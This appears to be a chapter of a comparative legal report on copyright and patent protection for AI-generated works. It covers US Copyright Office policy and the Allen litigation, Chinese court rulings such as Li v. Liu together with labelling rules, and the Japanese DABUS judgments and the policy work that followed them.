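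The Office published its conclusions on 29 January 2025 in the second part of a longer report on AI. It found that AI-generated output can have copyright only where a human author "has determined sufficient expressive elements" (U.S. Copyright Office, *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report*, 2025). A person can meet that test by creatively arranging or modifying the output, or by putting in their own work that is still perceptible in it, but not by prompting alone.

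The reasoning depends on the principle that copyright protects the expression of an idea but not the idea itself. The law firm Finnegan quotes the Office's view that prompts "essentially function as instructions that convey unprotectible ideas". The system then determines how those ideas are expressed, and the same prompt can produce many different outputs.

The Office tested this itself by giving an image generator a long prompt for a cat in glasses and a robe, reading a newspaper and smoking a pipe. According to Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, the result included a human hand and clothes under the robe, neither of which was in the prompt. The Office concluded that the system had made those choices.

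The Copyright Office concluded that revising a prompt many times does not earn copyright in the output. It compared the contrary argument to "sweat of the brow", the theory that hard work earns copyright, which the Supreme Court rejected in a 1991 case about a telephone directory. But the Office limited its conclusion to technology generally available at the time. According to HHR Art Law's *Copyright Office Issues Second Report on Generative AI* (2025), this leaves room for copyright in prompted works if prompts come to give users enough control over the expression.

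Most of the courts in Thaler's patent cases had said that reform was a matter for the legislature. On copyright, the Office, which advises Congress, recommended against new legislation. The Office considered four reasons to legislate: giving people an incentive to produce more works, helping creators with disabilities, keeping up with other countries, and making the law clearer. It concluded that "the case has not been made" for extending copyright to AI-generated content or for creating a new kind of right in it.

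The Copyright Office's report cites Howell's ruling that wholly AI-generated content has no copyright. The Office had already taken that position in Thaler's case before she ruled, so the citation shows that it agreed with the court, not that the court influenced it. The Office's position on prompts comes from its own guidance and its decision on *Zarya of the Dawn*, and no American judgment supported or contradicted it.

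### Allen v. Perlmutter

Allen's lawsuit could produce such a judgment. He sued in the federal court in Colorado on 26 September 2024. Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* records that his lawyer asked to withdraw in April 2025 because Allen had not paid all his bills. Judge William Martinez refused, and within days Allen had hired the lawyer who represents Thaler, although Allen said he had done a great deal to create his work and Thaler said he had done nothing to create his.

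On 25 August 2025, Allen applied for judgment without a trial, according to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter*, and Edward Lee, a law professor, filed a brief supporting him. The government opposed the motion on 16 January 2026 and asked for judgment in its own favour.

Allen argues that the law requires only originality, a low standard, and that 600 prompts necessarily meet it, according to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*. He also accuses the Office of a double standard, arguing that photographers own their lucky shots, so chance in making a picture cannot rule out copyright. He relies on a 1951 appeals ruling about engravings, in which the judges remarked that a copyist startled by a clap of thunder could adopt the resulting slip as his own.

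The government answers that the slip would still have come from the copyist's own hand, while Allen wants to adopt expression that came from somewhere else. It adds that photographers do not own everything in the frame. In a 2013 case about a photograph of a father carrying his daughter, the court held that copyright did not cover their pose, their clothes or the church behind them.

The government mainly compares AI users to people who pay others to make things. In *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), a woman who told programmers what her company's software should do was not an author of it. In 1990, a builder who gave a draftsman a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan and approved the finished drawings was not an author of the drawings. But in 1991, a man who had a printer combine several maps could be the author of the result, because he had directed the work in detail and the printer only had to carry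 it out.

The case depends on whether Midjourney was more like the programmers or the printer. The evidence favours the government. In its documentation at the time, Midjourney recommended short prompts and warned that "anything you leave out will be randomized". A user who asked for a party with no cake would probably get a cake. The prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve pitchers of different shapes and colours. Allen refused to disclose his prompts, likening it to explaining a magic trick. This hurts his case because the judge cannot compare what he asked for with what he got.

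Allen's point about where the standard came from is stronger. He complains that the Office turned "musings" from 1965 into a legal requirement. That year, Kaminstein described two cases, a computer that assists a human author and a machine that both conceives and executes the work. He did not say what happens when a person conceives a picture and a machine executes it, which is how Allen sees his own case. The government now writes that an author must "conceive and execute the expressive elements of a work". It can cite the Supreme Court's 1989 statement that the author is generally the person who translates an idea into a fixed expression. But the Office itself came up with the requirement of both conception and execution, and was the first to apply it to prompts.

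How closely Martinez reviews that formula could depend on whether it is law or fact. Since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, judges must interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading, but they still defer to its findings of fact. The government presents the refusal as settled law applied to facts about Midjourney, which would call for deference. If Allen is right that the Office invented a new legal standard, that standard gets no deference.

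Even a clear win for the government might leave open whether prompts can ever be enough for authorship. Allen claimed the whole picture, but he argues in his brief only that at least some of it reflects his creative decisions. Martinez could uphold the refusal just because an appreciable part of the picture was not Allen's. The government argues that if Allen wins, the court can only send his application back to the Office to reconsider.

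The technology has also changed since the Office reached its conclusion about "current generally available technology". A few weeks later, in early 2025, models began to appear that let users edit an image step by step in plain English, so each instruction can build on the last image. In its filing, the government sets these models aside and stresses that nothing in the record shows that Allen's first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney handled the 624th. An artist who uses the newer models to correct the pose, then the light, then the colour of a dress is closer to the photographer in the 1884 case than Allen was.

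*Copyrighting AI and Art* (IP & Media Law Updates, 2026) reported that both sides had finished their written arguments by May 2026, and expected the first court decision on how much human direction is enough for copyright. No ruling had surfaced by early December 2026.

### Sahni goes to court

Sahni sued in California on 8 May 2026 through his company, Suryast U.S. Enterprises, as PetaPixel's *Artist Sues Copyright Office Over its Refusal to Register His AI-Enhanced Photo* (2026) reports. He claims the Office applied a blanket rule without properly considering how he made the picture.

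According to IP & Media Law Updates, his facts may be stronger than Allen's because he began with his own photograph and its contents are visible in the result, and it is unclear what the Office would want him to disclaim. The 2025 report also helps him, since it accepts copyright in human works that remain perceptible in AI output. The Board did not apply that principle when it refused him in 2023.

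But the principle may give him less than he wants. The sunset and the outline of the building come from the photograph, which he can register without a lawsuit. He would gain more only if copyright also covered the new picture's brush strokes and colours, but the Board noted that he had told an interviewer that RAGHAV "chooses and creates the brush strokes and colour palette". His best hope is probably a registration that excludes the painted style.

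### AI-written software

These disputes concern pictures, and the sums at stake are small. The copyright scholar Andres Guadamuz (2026), in *AI has no copyright?*, argues that software will make the question impossible to ignore. He has seen people who dislike AI videos and songs say they will copy them because they believe AI works have no copyright. He traces this belief largely to *Zarya of the Dawn*, the Allen refusal and Thaler's defeat, and notes that all three are American.

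Software companies depend on copyright for their licences and much of their value, and AI systems now write a great deal of their code. Guadamuz cites several estimates of how much. Microsoft's chief executive put the share at 20 to 30 per cent of the code in its repositories in early 2025. Google reported in 2026 that AI generates 75 per cent of its new code, up from 25 per cent in 2024, and an OpenAI executive gave a figure of about 80 per cent. One industry estimate puts the share of new code generally at around half. If AI output has no copyright, much of the code in one of the world's most profitable industries is in the public domain. Guadamuz concludes that either the code is in the public domain or the law will have to accommodate it, unless existing law can already protect it.

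The figures make the popular version of the rule hard to believe, but they do not prove that anyone owns the code, since a rule with expensive consequences can still be the law. They also do not show how much of the code is AI-generated in the legal sense, because a programmer may have specified, corrected or rearranged what the system wrote. The Copyright Office has never endorsed the popular version. It has registered thousands of works containing AI material, and a program that people designed and assembled from AI-written parts could qualify as the comic book did.

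That protection would be narrow. A competitor who copied the whole program would infringe, but one who took a single AI-written function might not. *S.O.S. v. Payday*, the precedent that the government uses against Allen, also fits software better than art. The woman in that case told programmers what tasks the software should perform and wrote none of the code, much like someone who builds a program by instructing an AI system.

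American copyright owners can sue for infringement only after registering their work or being refused registration, and the 2023 guidance requires them to exclude AI-generated material that is more than trivial from their claims. In 2023 a court in New Mexico invalidated a registration because the claimant had knowingly failed to exclude somebody else's work. If a company registered its program as wholly human-written when AI wrote three quarters of it, any competitor it sued would have the same defence.

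## Do Chinese courts and regulators treat AI authorship alike?

Chinese courts and regulators agree that an AI system can be neither an author nor an inventor. Only the courts have said when a person who uses AI becomes the author of the result. Since 2023 several courts have recognized people's copyright in pictures they made with prompts, though the US Copyright Office says prompts alone are not enough for copyright. Since 2025 other plaintiffs have lost because they could not show how they, or the artist they bought from, had made the picture. Regulators have written rules on labelling AI output and naming inventors, but not on authorship. In September 2026 China's highest court chose to leave open the question of when a person who uses AI is the author.

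### Two disputes over text

In 2018 the Beijing law firm Feilin published an article about lawsuits in the film industry, and a copy appeared on a publishing platform owned by the search company Baidu. *On the Ownership of the Rights of Artificial Intelligence-Generated* reports that the firm had used legal data software that automatically selected and counted cases and drew charts. Feilin sued Baidu, and in April 2019 the Beijing Internet Court held that a report the software produced by itself had no copyright. Managing IP's *China* reports that the court required a work to be original and created by a natural person. Feilin still won, because the judges found that its lawyers had written the article's text themselves. SCL therefore counts this court among several that protected AI-assisted text in 2019 and 2020.

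The internet company Tencent had a seemingly harder case. In August 2018 its Dreamwriter program wrote a short stock market report, which another company copied. Nobody at Tencent had typed the sentences, but in December 2019 the Nanshan District People's Court in Shenzhen ruled that Tencent owned the copyright and awarded it 1,500 yuan in damages. The judges looked at the choices Tencent's staff had made before the program ran, namely the data, the conditions that would trigger an article, the template and the sample texts that set its style.

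The two rulings are compatible because Feilin's lawyers had run a search in somebody else's software, while Tencent's staff had decided in advance what their program's articles would look like. Tencent also benefited from a Chinese copyright rule that treats a company as the author of a work if the company organises it, the work represents the company's will, and the company takes responsibility for it. Chinese law therefore already recognised non-human authors, but these were organisations that could sue, and no court extended the idea to software.

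### Li v. Liu

The ruling that drew attention to Chinese law on AI authorship concerned a picture of a young woman at dusk. *Protecting AI-Generated Images as Works of Fine Art in China* (Lin, 2025) describes the case, Li Yunkai v. Liu Yuanchun, as the country's first judgment on AI-generated images. Li made the picture with the image generator Stable Diffusion on 24 February 2023 and posted it on the social media platform Xiaohongshu under the tag "AI illustration". On 2 March, Liu used it to illustrate a poem Liu had written and posted on Baidu's platform, without the watermark that identified Li's account. Li asked for an apology and 5,000 yuan.

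The full judgment in *Li v. Liu* (Beijing Internet Court, 2023) describes how Li made the picture. Li used Stable Diffusion, which turns random noise into an image over a number of steps, guided by the user's words. Li downloaded two free models that other people had built, one of them for women in traditional Chinese dress. Li typed about two dozen phrases for what the picture should show, such as "Japan idol", "golden hour" and "film grain", and more than a hundred for what it should leave out. Li set the number of steps, the height of the picture, how closely the software should follow the words, and the seed, a number that fixes the starting noise. Li then changed the weight of the dress model, lowered the seed by one, and added words such as "shy" and "cool pose", producing a new picture after each change. Liu used the fourth picture.

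Article 3 of the Copyright Law protects intellectual achievements in literature, art or science that are original and have some form of expression. The picture clearly looked like art, so the case depended on whether it was an intellectual achievement and original.

The judges required an intellectual achievement to reflect a natural person's intellectual input. They found this input in Li's choices about the woman's appearance, the prompts and their order, the settings, and the final picture. Originality required personal expression, which excludes "mechanical" results that anyone following the same formula would get. The judges conceded that the model had drawn practically all the lines and colours, but they found that Li had designed the figure with words and the composition with settings, and had shown taste and judgment in revising the result. Li changed individual prompts or settings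 in front of the court and got different pictures, which the judges took as evidence that different users would produce different things. They added that, in general, the more specific a request is and the more it differs from other people's, the more personal expression the picture contains.

The judges then had to decide who the author was. The model could not be the author because the law limits authorship to people and organisations. They also ruled out its designers, who had made a tool, had no picture in mind, and had disclaimed any right to its output in their licence. This left Li, the user, as the possible author. The judges considered the comparison with a client who commissions a painter, which the US Copyright Office uses to deny authorship to people who write prompts. They accepted that the painter is normally the author, but only because a painter has a will and makes his own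 judgments. They reasoned that a model has no will, so the user was a person creating with a tool.

This argument shows that nobody else could claim to be the author, but not that Li did enough to be one. If the model settled the shape of the face without any will, perhaps nobody chose it. Some of Li's input is also weak evidence of authorship. Li copied nearly all the phrases about what to leave out from an online forum, and lowering a seed by one replaces the starting noise with an unrelated pattern, which is closer to trying again at random than to directing a picture. The words Li added are better evidence, since they specified the woman's pose and where she should look.

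Liu's weak defence made the case easier to decide. He said he could not remember where he had found the picture and had made no money from it. He also argued that such pictures were nearly worthless, citing an online listing that offered more than 12,000 of them for 9.9 yuan. He did not seriously contest how Li had made the picture, and the judges twice relied on the absence of contrary evidence. They ordered Liu to apologise and pay 500 yuan, the lowest sum the statute allows.

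### Plaintiffs who could not show their work

Courts in Changshu, a city near Shanghai, and in Wuhan reasoned much like the Beijing judges. According to *Intellectual Property 2026* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the plaintiffs in both places had repeatedly rewritten their prompts, adjusted settings and given several reasons for choosing the final picture.

In March 2025, the People's Court of Zhangjiagang, next to Changshu, refused copyright protection to AI-generated images. Technology's Legal Edge's *A Chinese court finds that AI-generated images are not protected by copyright* (2025) reports that the plaintiff had asked Midjourney for a children's chair with a jelly texture in the shape of a cute pink butterfly. She posted three of the resulting images on Xiaohongshu with her prompts, hoping to interest furniture makers. After talks with one group of companies failed, the companies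 entered similar prompts into Midjourney, reworked the results several times, and sold butterfly chairs. She claimed 200,000 yuan and lost, and the Suzhou Intermediate People's Court rejected her appeal.

She had changed nothing after the first output, and she could not get the same pictures again from almost identical prompts. The judges took the variation as a sign that the designs did not come from her. That she revised nothing is a sound reason for refusing protection, but her failure to reproduce the pictures is a poor one. Li could reproduce the portrait because Stable Diffusion let Li fix the seed. Being able to reproduce a random result does not mean that a person chose it. An artist who directs every detail over fifty rounds might be unable to reproduce any of the resulting pictures.

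The Beijing Internet Court, which had decided *Li v. Liu*, announced on 16 September 2025 that it had refused copyright protection for an AI-generated picture. Zhou, who creates online content, had sued a company for using the picture, of a cat-shaped crystal pendant, in its promotions. The company said that the two sides had worked out the prompts together. China IP Law Update's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection* reports that Zhou had no records from the time and offered a re-creation made during the lawsuit. The court found that the re-creation had no value as evidence, because Zhou had let the software describe the finished picture instead of supplying the original prompts. Zhou also lost on appeal. Li's evidence had also included a re-creation, but that one used the original prompts, settings and seed and reproduced the disputed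 picture.

Wang Yanjie, a judge of the court, explained that whoever claims a right must prove it, as with any other work. Since making a picture with AI takes much less intellectual effort than painting one, courts need to look closely at each case. Wang advised creators to think about "leaving traces of the process" by keeping prompts, drafts and records of what they selected and changed.

In June 2026 the Guangzhou Internet Court went further, in a case where nobody admitted to using AI. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly AI bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree, describes the case. Shi had bought the copyright in a Dragon Boat Festival illustration from an artist, Cui, and sued a college that used it in an article on WeChat, the messaging app. The college produced reports from AI-detection software that put the probability of AI generation at 99.65%, and it pointed out hands with too many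 or too few fingers. Shi had a copyright registration certificate, the purchase contract, proof of payment and screenshots of the picture's layers, but none of this showed how anyone had drawn the picture. The judges brought Cui into the case, but Cui never appeared.

The court gave the detection reports limited weight, and only alongside the other evidence. Once that evidence made AI generation likely, Shi had to show what a human had contributed, and could not. The court left open whether AI had made the illustration and held this uncertainty against Shi, the plaintiff. An artist who draws by hand and throws away the sketches could therefore lose in the same way, as could anyone who buys a picture without the working files.

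Courts still protect AI-assisted work when the human effort is clear. Redfearn reports in *China court decision on AI copyright creation and copying* that the Huangpu District People's Court in Guangzhou convicted two people over AI-generated short dramas after finding that the dramas' makers had put in significant intellectual effort. It was China's first criminal verdict of that kind.

| Case | Human input before the court | Copyright? |
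|---|---|---|
| Feilin v. Baidu (2019) | Software compiled a report; lawyers wrote their own article | Only in the article |
| Tencent Dreamwriter (2019) | Staff chose data, triggers, template and style | Yes |
| *Li v. Liu* (2023) | Prompts, settings, three revisions, selection | Yes |
| Changshu and Wuhan (cases filed 2024) | Repeated prompts and adjustments, reasons for selection | Yes |
| Butterfly chairs (2025) | One pass of prompts, no revision | No |
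| Cat pendant (2025) | No original records | No |
| Dragon Boat illustration (2026) | No account of how the artist worked | No |
| Short dramas (2026) | Significant intellectual effort | Yes |

Lawyers disagree about whether the law has changed. Li and colleagues see a liberal period in 2023 and 2024, followed by a stricter one in which plaintiffs need complete records. Technology's Legal Edge argues that the courts have required a person to contribute original intellectual input throughout, and have applied that same principle to different facts.

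Li would probably still win today, with the original file, the exact settings and three rounds of revision as evidence. The designer of the butterfly chairs might have done better in 2023, because the Beijing judges counted choosing the prompts and the final picture as intellectual input, and she had done both. The principle has therefore stayed the same, but the courts now ask for more input and better proof of it. The difference is unlikely to be regional, because Changshu and Zhangjiagang both belong to Suzhou and share an appeal court.

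### Who has to follow a Chinese judgment

Statutes are the main source of law in China, and a judgment does not bind other courts the way a UK Supreme Court ruling binds British ones. Judges spread their views by publishing "typical cases", selected judgments with a comment on why they matter. China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence* explains that these cases educate the public and guide lower courts without binding them. Those selected by the Supreme People's Court carry the most weight.

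The Beijing Internet Court put *Li v. Liu* first among eight typical AI cases it released on 10 September 2025. By then the judgment had appeared on official lists of the year's most important legal events. The Supreme People's Court had endorsed two of the eight, one on cloned voices and one on virtual images of real people, but not *Li v. Liu*.

The internet courts in Hangzhou, Beijing and Guangzhou are well placed to spread a view because disputes about online material go to them first. But they stand near the bottom of the court system, and no higher court reviewed the reasoning in *Li v. Liu* because neither side appealed. Liu had little reason to, with only 500 yuan at stake. Ma (2025), in *Trade Marks & Copyright 2025*, warned that the early rulings for AI users came from basic-level courts and might not represent Chinese practice, and that several scholars objected to them because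 they think only a human creation can be a work. Appeal courts have since upheld two rulings against AI users.

The judgment has received much more attention abroad than its rank would suggest. Law students at George Washington University translated it into English within weeks. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026 Comparisons* (2026) still presents it as the Chinese threshold for copyright, which sufficient work on prompts can meet, so a reader relying on that entry would not expect the cat pendant claim to fail.

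In March 2026, Judge Li Jian of the Supreme People's Court described a cautious, case-by-case approach to AI disputes, in which the court would publish representative cases and distil rules from individual rulings, according to MLex's *China's top court drafts AI guidance, signals case-by-case approach to disputes* (2026). On 7 September the court issued 24 provisions on AI disputes in general. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that these are a judicial policy document, not a formal judicial interpretation. They tell judges how to apply existing statutes, which gives them great practical authority although they create no new law.

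The document does not settle whether AI-generated content can have copyright. Zhao reports that the court acknowledged significant disagreement on this during drafting and concluded that judges needed more experience first. Six days earlier, on 1 September, an amended formal interpretation on copyright disputes took effect. The main changes listed in Lexis China's *SPC Amends Judicial Interpretation on Copyright Civil Disputes* concern fair use, reprinting in newspapers and similar matters, not AI output. The highest court did not endorse or correct *Li v. Liu* in either document.

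### Industrial policy or ordinary copyright law?

Some of the courts' statements support the view that they are helping the AI industry. The Beijing Internet Court released its typical cases "to better serve and safeguard" the development of AI. The judges in *Li v. Liu* wrote that encouraging people to create with the newest tools would benefit the technology as well as art. *China's top court says it treats AI cases with care* (Dang, 2026) reports that the president of the Supreme People's Court, in his 2026 report to the national legislature, said courts had left room for AI companies to innovate and make mistakes. The September provisions require victims of AI harm to prove fault unless a statute provides otherwise, and the court justified this by the danger of discouraging innovation.

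But that last rule concerns liability, where AI companies are the defendants and clearly benefit. They hardly appear in the authorship cases, and the court in *Li v. Liu* denied Stable Diffusion's designers any claim to its output. The winners were mostly users, and protecting their pictures helps the makers of image generators only if it leads more people to use the generators. A government that wanted to encourage such use would not make users keep every draft or let their claims fail because a log file was missing.

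Ordinary originality rules explain the authorship rulings better than industrial policy does. As they would with a photograph, the courts ask which choices the claimant made, and they leave the burden of proof on the claimant. Industrial policy may explain how generous the Beijing judges were in 2023, when they treated copied phrases and a changed seed as part of a creative process, but it does not explain why courts have refused protection in other cases.

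### Labels, inventors and an unwritten AI law

The rule on AI output that affects most Chinese users concerns labelling and does not cover copyright. Measures in force since 1 September 2025 require anyone who posts AI-generated content online to declare it and to use the platform's labelling function. Article 10 also forbids maliciously removing, altering or forging the labels.

The Beijing judges had already told users to do much the same. In *Li v. Liu* they held that good faith and the public's right to know obliged Li to disclose the use of AI, and that labelling the image "AI illustration" was enough. In a later case before the same court, a platform had hidden a user's 200-word post about learning to drive as unlabelled AI content and banned the user, Tang, for a day. The court agreed that users must label AI content truthfully, but held the platform in breach of contract because it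 had not adequately explained its algorithm's decision.

So the labelling measures are consistent with the court rulings, but they probably did not come from them. Earlier rules had required companies to label some synthetic content since January 2023, ten months before *Li v. Liu*, and the duty that ruling placed on users follows naturally from those rules. The labelling measures may now be influencing the courts instead. Commenting on the cat pendant, Wang urged the industry to help put the measures into effect to prevent abuse of copyright. Merits & Tree lists platform labels among the evidence a defendant can use to suggest that AI made a picture. Creators don't lose copyright by labelling their work honestly, but they are then more likely to face the question that Zhou and Shi could not answer.

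Chinese patent regulators have been more definite than the copyright courts, and they reached their position without relying on a court ruling. Managing IP's *Can AI be an inventor?* reported that the Chinese patent office already held that inventors must be natural persons when nobody had yet filed an application there in an AI system's name. National Law Review (2020) reported that the office's draft guidelines of late 2020 ruled out AI inventors. The office first rejected the DABUS application in April 2021. Thaler asked for a re-examination, relying among other things on the good-faith requirement in Article 7 of the Civil Code, according to a WIPO timeline. This fits his campaign's argument that naming a human would be dishonest.

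The office upheld its refusal in January 2024. According to WIPO's summary, it reasoned that naming the inventor is meant to show who holds the rights, that an inventor must be able to hold rights under civil law, and that an inventor must be a natural person. The last requirement excludes companies, which can hold rights under Chinese civil law and can be authors but not inventors.

Thaler's challenge in the Beijing Intellectual Property Court was still pending in September 2026. ip fray's *China's top court reinforces human-inventor rule* reported that the Supreme People's Court had already backed the office's position, which leaves the judges in Beijing little room to decide otherwise. The highest court backed a rule on inventors before the only Chinese test case was over, although it was still unwilling to state one on authors after seven years of judgments. The most likely reason is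 that hardly anyone in China disputes the rule on inventors.

How much a person must do to be the inventor is less settled. Chinese regulations define an inventor as someone who makes a creative contribution to the substantive features of the invention, according to Legal 500's *Outline of Patent Applications for AI related Inventions in China* (2025). In December 2024 the patent office published guidelines on AI-related applications, and JETRO's *常见问题解答* (2024) contains the accompanying questions and answers. The test is whether a natural person made a substantial contribution. Anyone who did can be the inventor, according to SOFTIC, and if nobody did, the applicant has no inventor to name.

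This is close to the copyright courts' distinction between a person using a tool and a machine working by itself. Both bodies start from the Civil Code's list of who can hold rights, which explains the resemblance without either having borrowed from the other. The standards could still give different results in practice. A chemist who chose one molecule from an AI system's list could cite *Li v. Liu*, where selecting the picture counted in Li's favour, but a patent examiner would ask whether the choice contributed to the invention's substantive features. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court hears both Thaler's challenge and appeals from the Beijing Internet Court, so it could reconcile the two standards if a suitable case arose.

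The Copyright Law does not mention AI output, and China has no comprehensive AI law. In July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said it would speed up work on one, according to Merits & Tree's bulletin for that month. The law's drafters have good reasons to leave authorship out, since the highest court has just called for more experience on the subject and the labelling rules work whether or not a picture has an author.

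## Do legislatures act when a court asks them to?

Two Japanese courts told Thaler that patents for AI-generated inventions were a matter for legislation. The government was already studying the subject when they ruled. By June 2026 the patent office had commissioned three studies and was proposing more research, but had not proposed a bill. German and Swiss courts left legislators with much less to do, because they allowed the person who had set the AI to work to be named as the inventor.

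### What the Japanese courts decided

In August 2020 Thaler began the Japanese stage of his international patent application and gave the inventor's name as "DABUS, the artificial intelligence that autonomously made the present invention". The Japan Patent Office told him to name a human. He replied that nothing in the Patent Act forbade naming a machine, and the office dismissed the application in October 2021. He lost in the Tokyo District Court on 16 May 2024 and on appeal on 30 January 2025.

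On appeal, the Intellectual Property High Court (2025) reasoned that the Patent Act creates patent rights, so nobody can have one unless the Act provides for it. Only two articles of the Act set out who first holds the right to a patent. Article 29 gives it to "a person that invents", which the judges took to mean someone who can hold rights. Article 35 lets an employer hold it from the start if an employee makes the invention at work and a contract or company rule says so, and an employee is always human. Article 29 alone might have covered companies, since they can hold rights too, but the judges read the two articles together to exclude both companies and machines from Article 29.

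The Act's wording supported this reading. It requires either a *shimei* (a human being's full name) or a *meishō* (an organisation's name) for applicants and patent owners, but specifically a *shimei* for inventors.

Thaler pointed out that the British, Australian and New Zealand statutes list the people who may receive a patent, but Japan's does not. The judges answered that a gap in the statute cannot create a right. He also argued from property law that the owner of a cow owns its calves. This failed under Japanese law because the Civil Code allows ownership only of tangible things, and an AI system is not one. Finally, he cited the TRIPS Agreement, the trade treaty that obliges its members to grant patents in all fields of technology, but the treaty does not define an invention, and the judges did not believe its drafters had machines in mind.

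Thaler's best argument was that requiring a human inventor would lead some applicants to name a person who invented nothing. Only the person with the true right to an invention can ask the office to cancel a patent on that ground, and a machine-made invention has no such person. The judges conceded that the existing law was not written with this problem in mind. They noted that an examiner could still refuse such an application and that a company accused of infringement could raise the point in its defence. They left the rest of the problem to legislators.

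Their referral was much more detailed than the remark about amending the Act that the UK Supreme Court had endorsed. They wrote that a patent is "not a heaven-sent natural right" but a tool of industrial policy, so whether to extend it to machines' inventions "requires a discussion for legislation". They also suggested discussing whether a patent on an AI-generated invention should carry the same rights as an ordinary one, which generally lasts 20 years and lets the owner stop all commercial use of the invention.

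The district court had shown more urgency. *AI as an Inventor of Patents?* (Yabe, 2025) explains that the court listed parts of patent law that fit a machine inventor badly, such as the length of a patent and the standard of a "person skilled in the art". The court ended by saying that Japan should consider legislation and reach a conclusion as soon as possible.

The Supreme Court ended the case on 4 March 2026. SOFTIC, a Japanese centre for software law, reports that the court dismissed the appeal, while the patent office says the court declined to accept the case. Either way, the High Court's judgment is now final, and the Supreme Court added no reasoning of its own. The lawyer who wrote SOFTIC's note hoped, as the High Court had, that legislation would settle the question.

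### The government started first

The government already knew of the policy concerns the High Court raised, because they came from one of its own committees. To show why the question needed wide discussion, the court quoted a report the committee had issued nine years earlier, in April 2016. The committee had worried that if the law treated AI-created works like human ones, the people who controlled AI systems could monopolise vast amounts of information.

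| Date | Courts | Government |
|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | | Committee warns that AI owners could monopolise information |
| March 2024 | | First study for the patent office finds no reason for immediate change |
| 16 May 2024 | District court rules against Thaler and asks for a quick answer | |
| 2024 | | Annual intellectual property programme asks for work on autonomous AI inventions |
| November 2024 | | Patent advisory subcommittee opens a new round of talks |
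| 30 January 2025 | High Court rules against Thaler | |
| March 2025 | | Second study |
| June 2025 | | New annual programme asks the subcommittee for conclusions |
| 4 March 2026 | Supreme Court ends the case | |
| March 2026 | | Third study |
| 16 June 2026 | | Patent office proposes further research |

The March 2024 study, which Deloitte Tohmatsu (2024) carried out for the patent office, came out before either judgment. The office sent a questionnaire to 125 companies and research bodies that use AI. Forty-five answered, and 12 gave interviews. The experts who reviewed the results saw no special reason to change patent protection immediately.

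In April 2025 the Japan Patent Office told its subcommittee that it would use the High Court's definition of an "AI invention", one that an AI system makes autonomously, as a reference for the discussion. Two months later it wrote that Japan was expected to consider legislation on AI inventions and reach a conclusion as soon as possible, nearly repeating the district court's wording. It also proposed that an AI system should not count as an inventor. By the test set out at the start, the judgments influenced the agenda and its language, but the project and the rule about human inventors came before them.

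The government also took up the subject in its June 2025 programme. The intellectual property headquarters, which the prime minister chairs, adopted the programme on 3 June, according to Japio, a Japanese patent information organisation. Yabe reads it as a call for prompt legislative action. The programme lists several people who might count as inventors when a company uses AI, including those who choose the training data or adjust the system, those who write the prompts and those who check the results. It asks the patent subcommittee to decide who qualifies.

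Yabe also presents Japan's AI promotion act, which parliament passed on 28 May 2025, as a response to the DABUS case. That is hard to believe, because the government sent the bill to parliament in February, within weeks of the High Court's judgment, and the act is about promoting AI research and use.

A year later the emphasis had moved. The Cabinet Secretariat's 2026 programme mentions patents among several rights whose relation to AI output raises new problems. But *Japan’s 2026 IP plan moves AI copyright, piracy battles into growth strategy* (Sekiguchi, 2026) highlights four plans, none of which concerns inventors: a transparency code for generative AI, stronger civil remedies, collective enforcement of rights and fuller company reports on intellectual property.

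### What the advisers made of it

The court's referral ended up with the patent office, which had won the case. The office runs the subcommittee and writes the papers it discusses. The subcommittee consists of academics, lawyers, industry representatives and a member from the Tokyo District Court.

The office gave members a shared example by describing four ways to invent a glue that sets in freezing weather. In the first, people do everything themselves. In the second, people do most of the work and use AI to brainstorm or sort test results. In the third, an AI system built to design glues does most of the work, and people check and adjust its output. In the fourth, the system identifies that outdoor workers struggle in the cold, selects a better glue as a solution, and designs and tests one without human involvement. In April 2025, the office expected the third in the near future and thought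 the fourth was far off. AI has advanced quickly since, and by June 2026 the office was again asking how capable it was.

Japanese courts treat someone as the inventor if they were creatively involved in giving concrete form to the technically distinctive part of the invention. If an AI system did that for a new glue, the researcher who asked it for a better glue may not qualify, and the invention would then have no inventor even though people worked on it. The patent office thought this might discourage companies from using AI or from publishing what they found with it. In June 2025 it suggested looking at a "flexible interpretation" of "inventor", which might extend to someone who had built an AI system to solve that particular problem.

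The minutes of that meeting, the Japan Patent Office's *産業構造審議会知的財産分科会 第54回特許制度小委員会 議事録*, show little enthusiasm for a major change to the inventorship test. Imamura, a member, could not see which worthy inventions the current test would exclude. Imamura reasoned that the developer of a new AI system can patent the system, while the result of merely adjusting a prompt to a publicly available one may be too obvious to deserve a patent. Tamura, another member, was happy for the office to explain how the existing test applies to AI. He said that dropping the requirement that a person contribute to the distinctive part of an invention would be a much bigger step and was unnecessary.

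Imamura also found a way to accommodate the High Court's judgment without amending the Act. The court had not decided whether a machine's output can be an "invention" as the Act defines the word. The law could therefore accept that it is one and still refuse a patent because it has no human inventor. AI-generated inventions would then stay unpatented, but examiners could cite them against later applicants who claim the same thing.

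The chairman, Tamai, probably identified the real problem when he closed the discussion. He said that after the DABUS rulings, hardly anyone will name a machine as the inventor again. People who did little more than adjust a prompt will name themselves, and the patent office will struggle to prove otherwise.

The March 2026 study, which Mitsubishi UFJ Research and Consulting (2026) did for the patent office, tested these ideas by interviewing 11 companies and research institutes, from carmakers to chemical firms, and five academics and lawyers. It separated inventions about AI, such as a new training method, from inventions made with AI. It divided the second group into AI-assisted inventions, such as a drug developed faster with AI, and autonomous, or AI-generated, inventions.

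The companies' views on autonomous inventions differed by industry. Drug companies wanted patents for them, because a molecule found by an AI system still needs enormous sums and years of testing before anyone can sell it. Electrical and IT companies feared that rich foreign AI developers would collect patents in huge numbers. The 2016 committee had the same worry, but not about foreign developers in particular. A carmaker made the same objection as the Canadian board, that an AI system needs no incentive.

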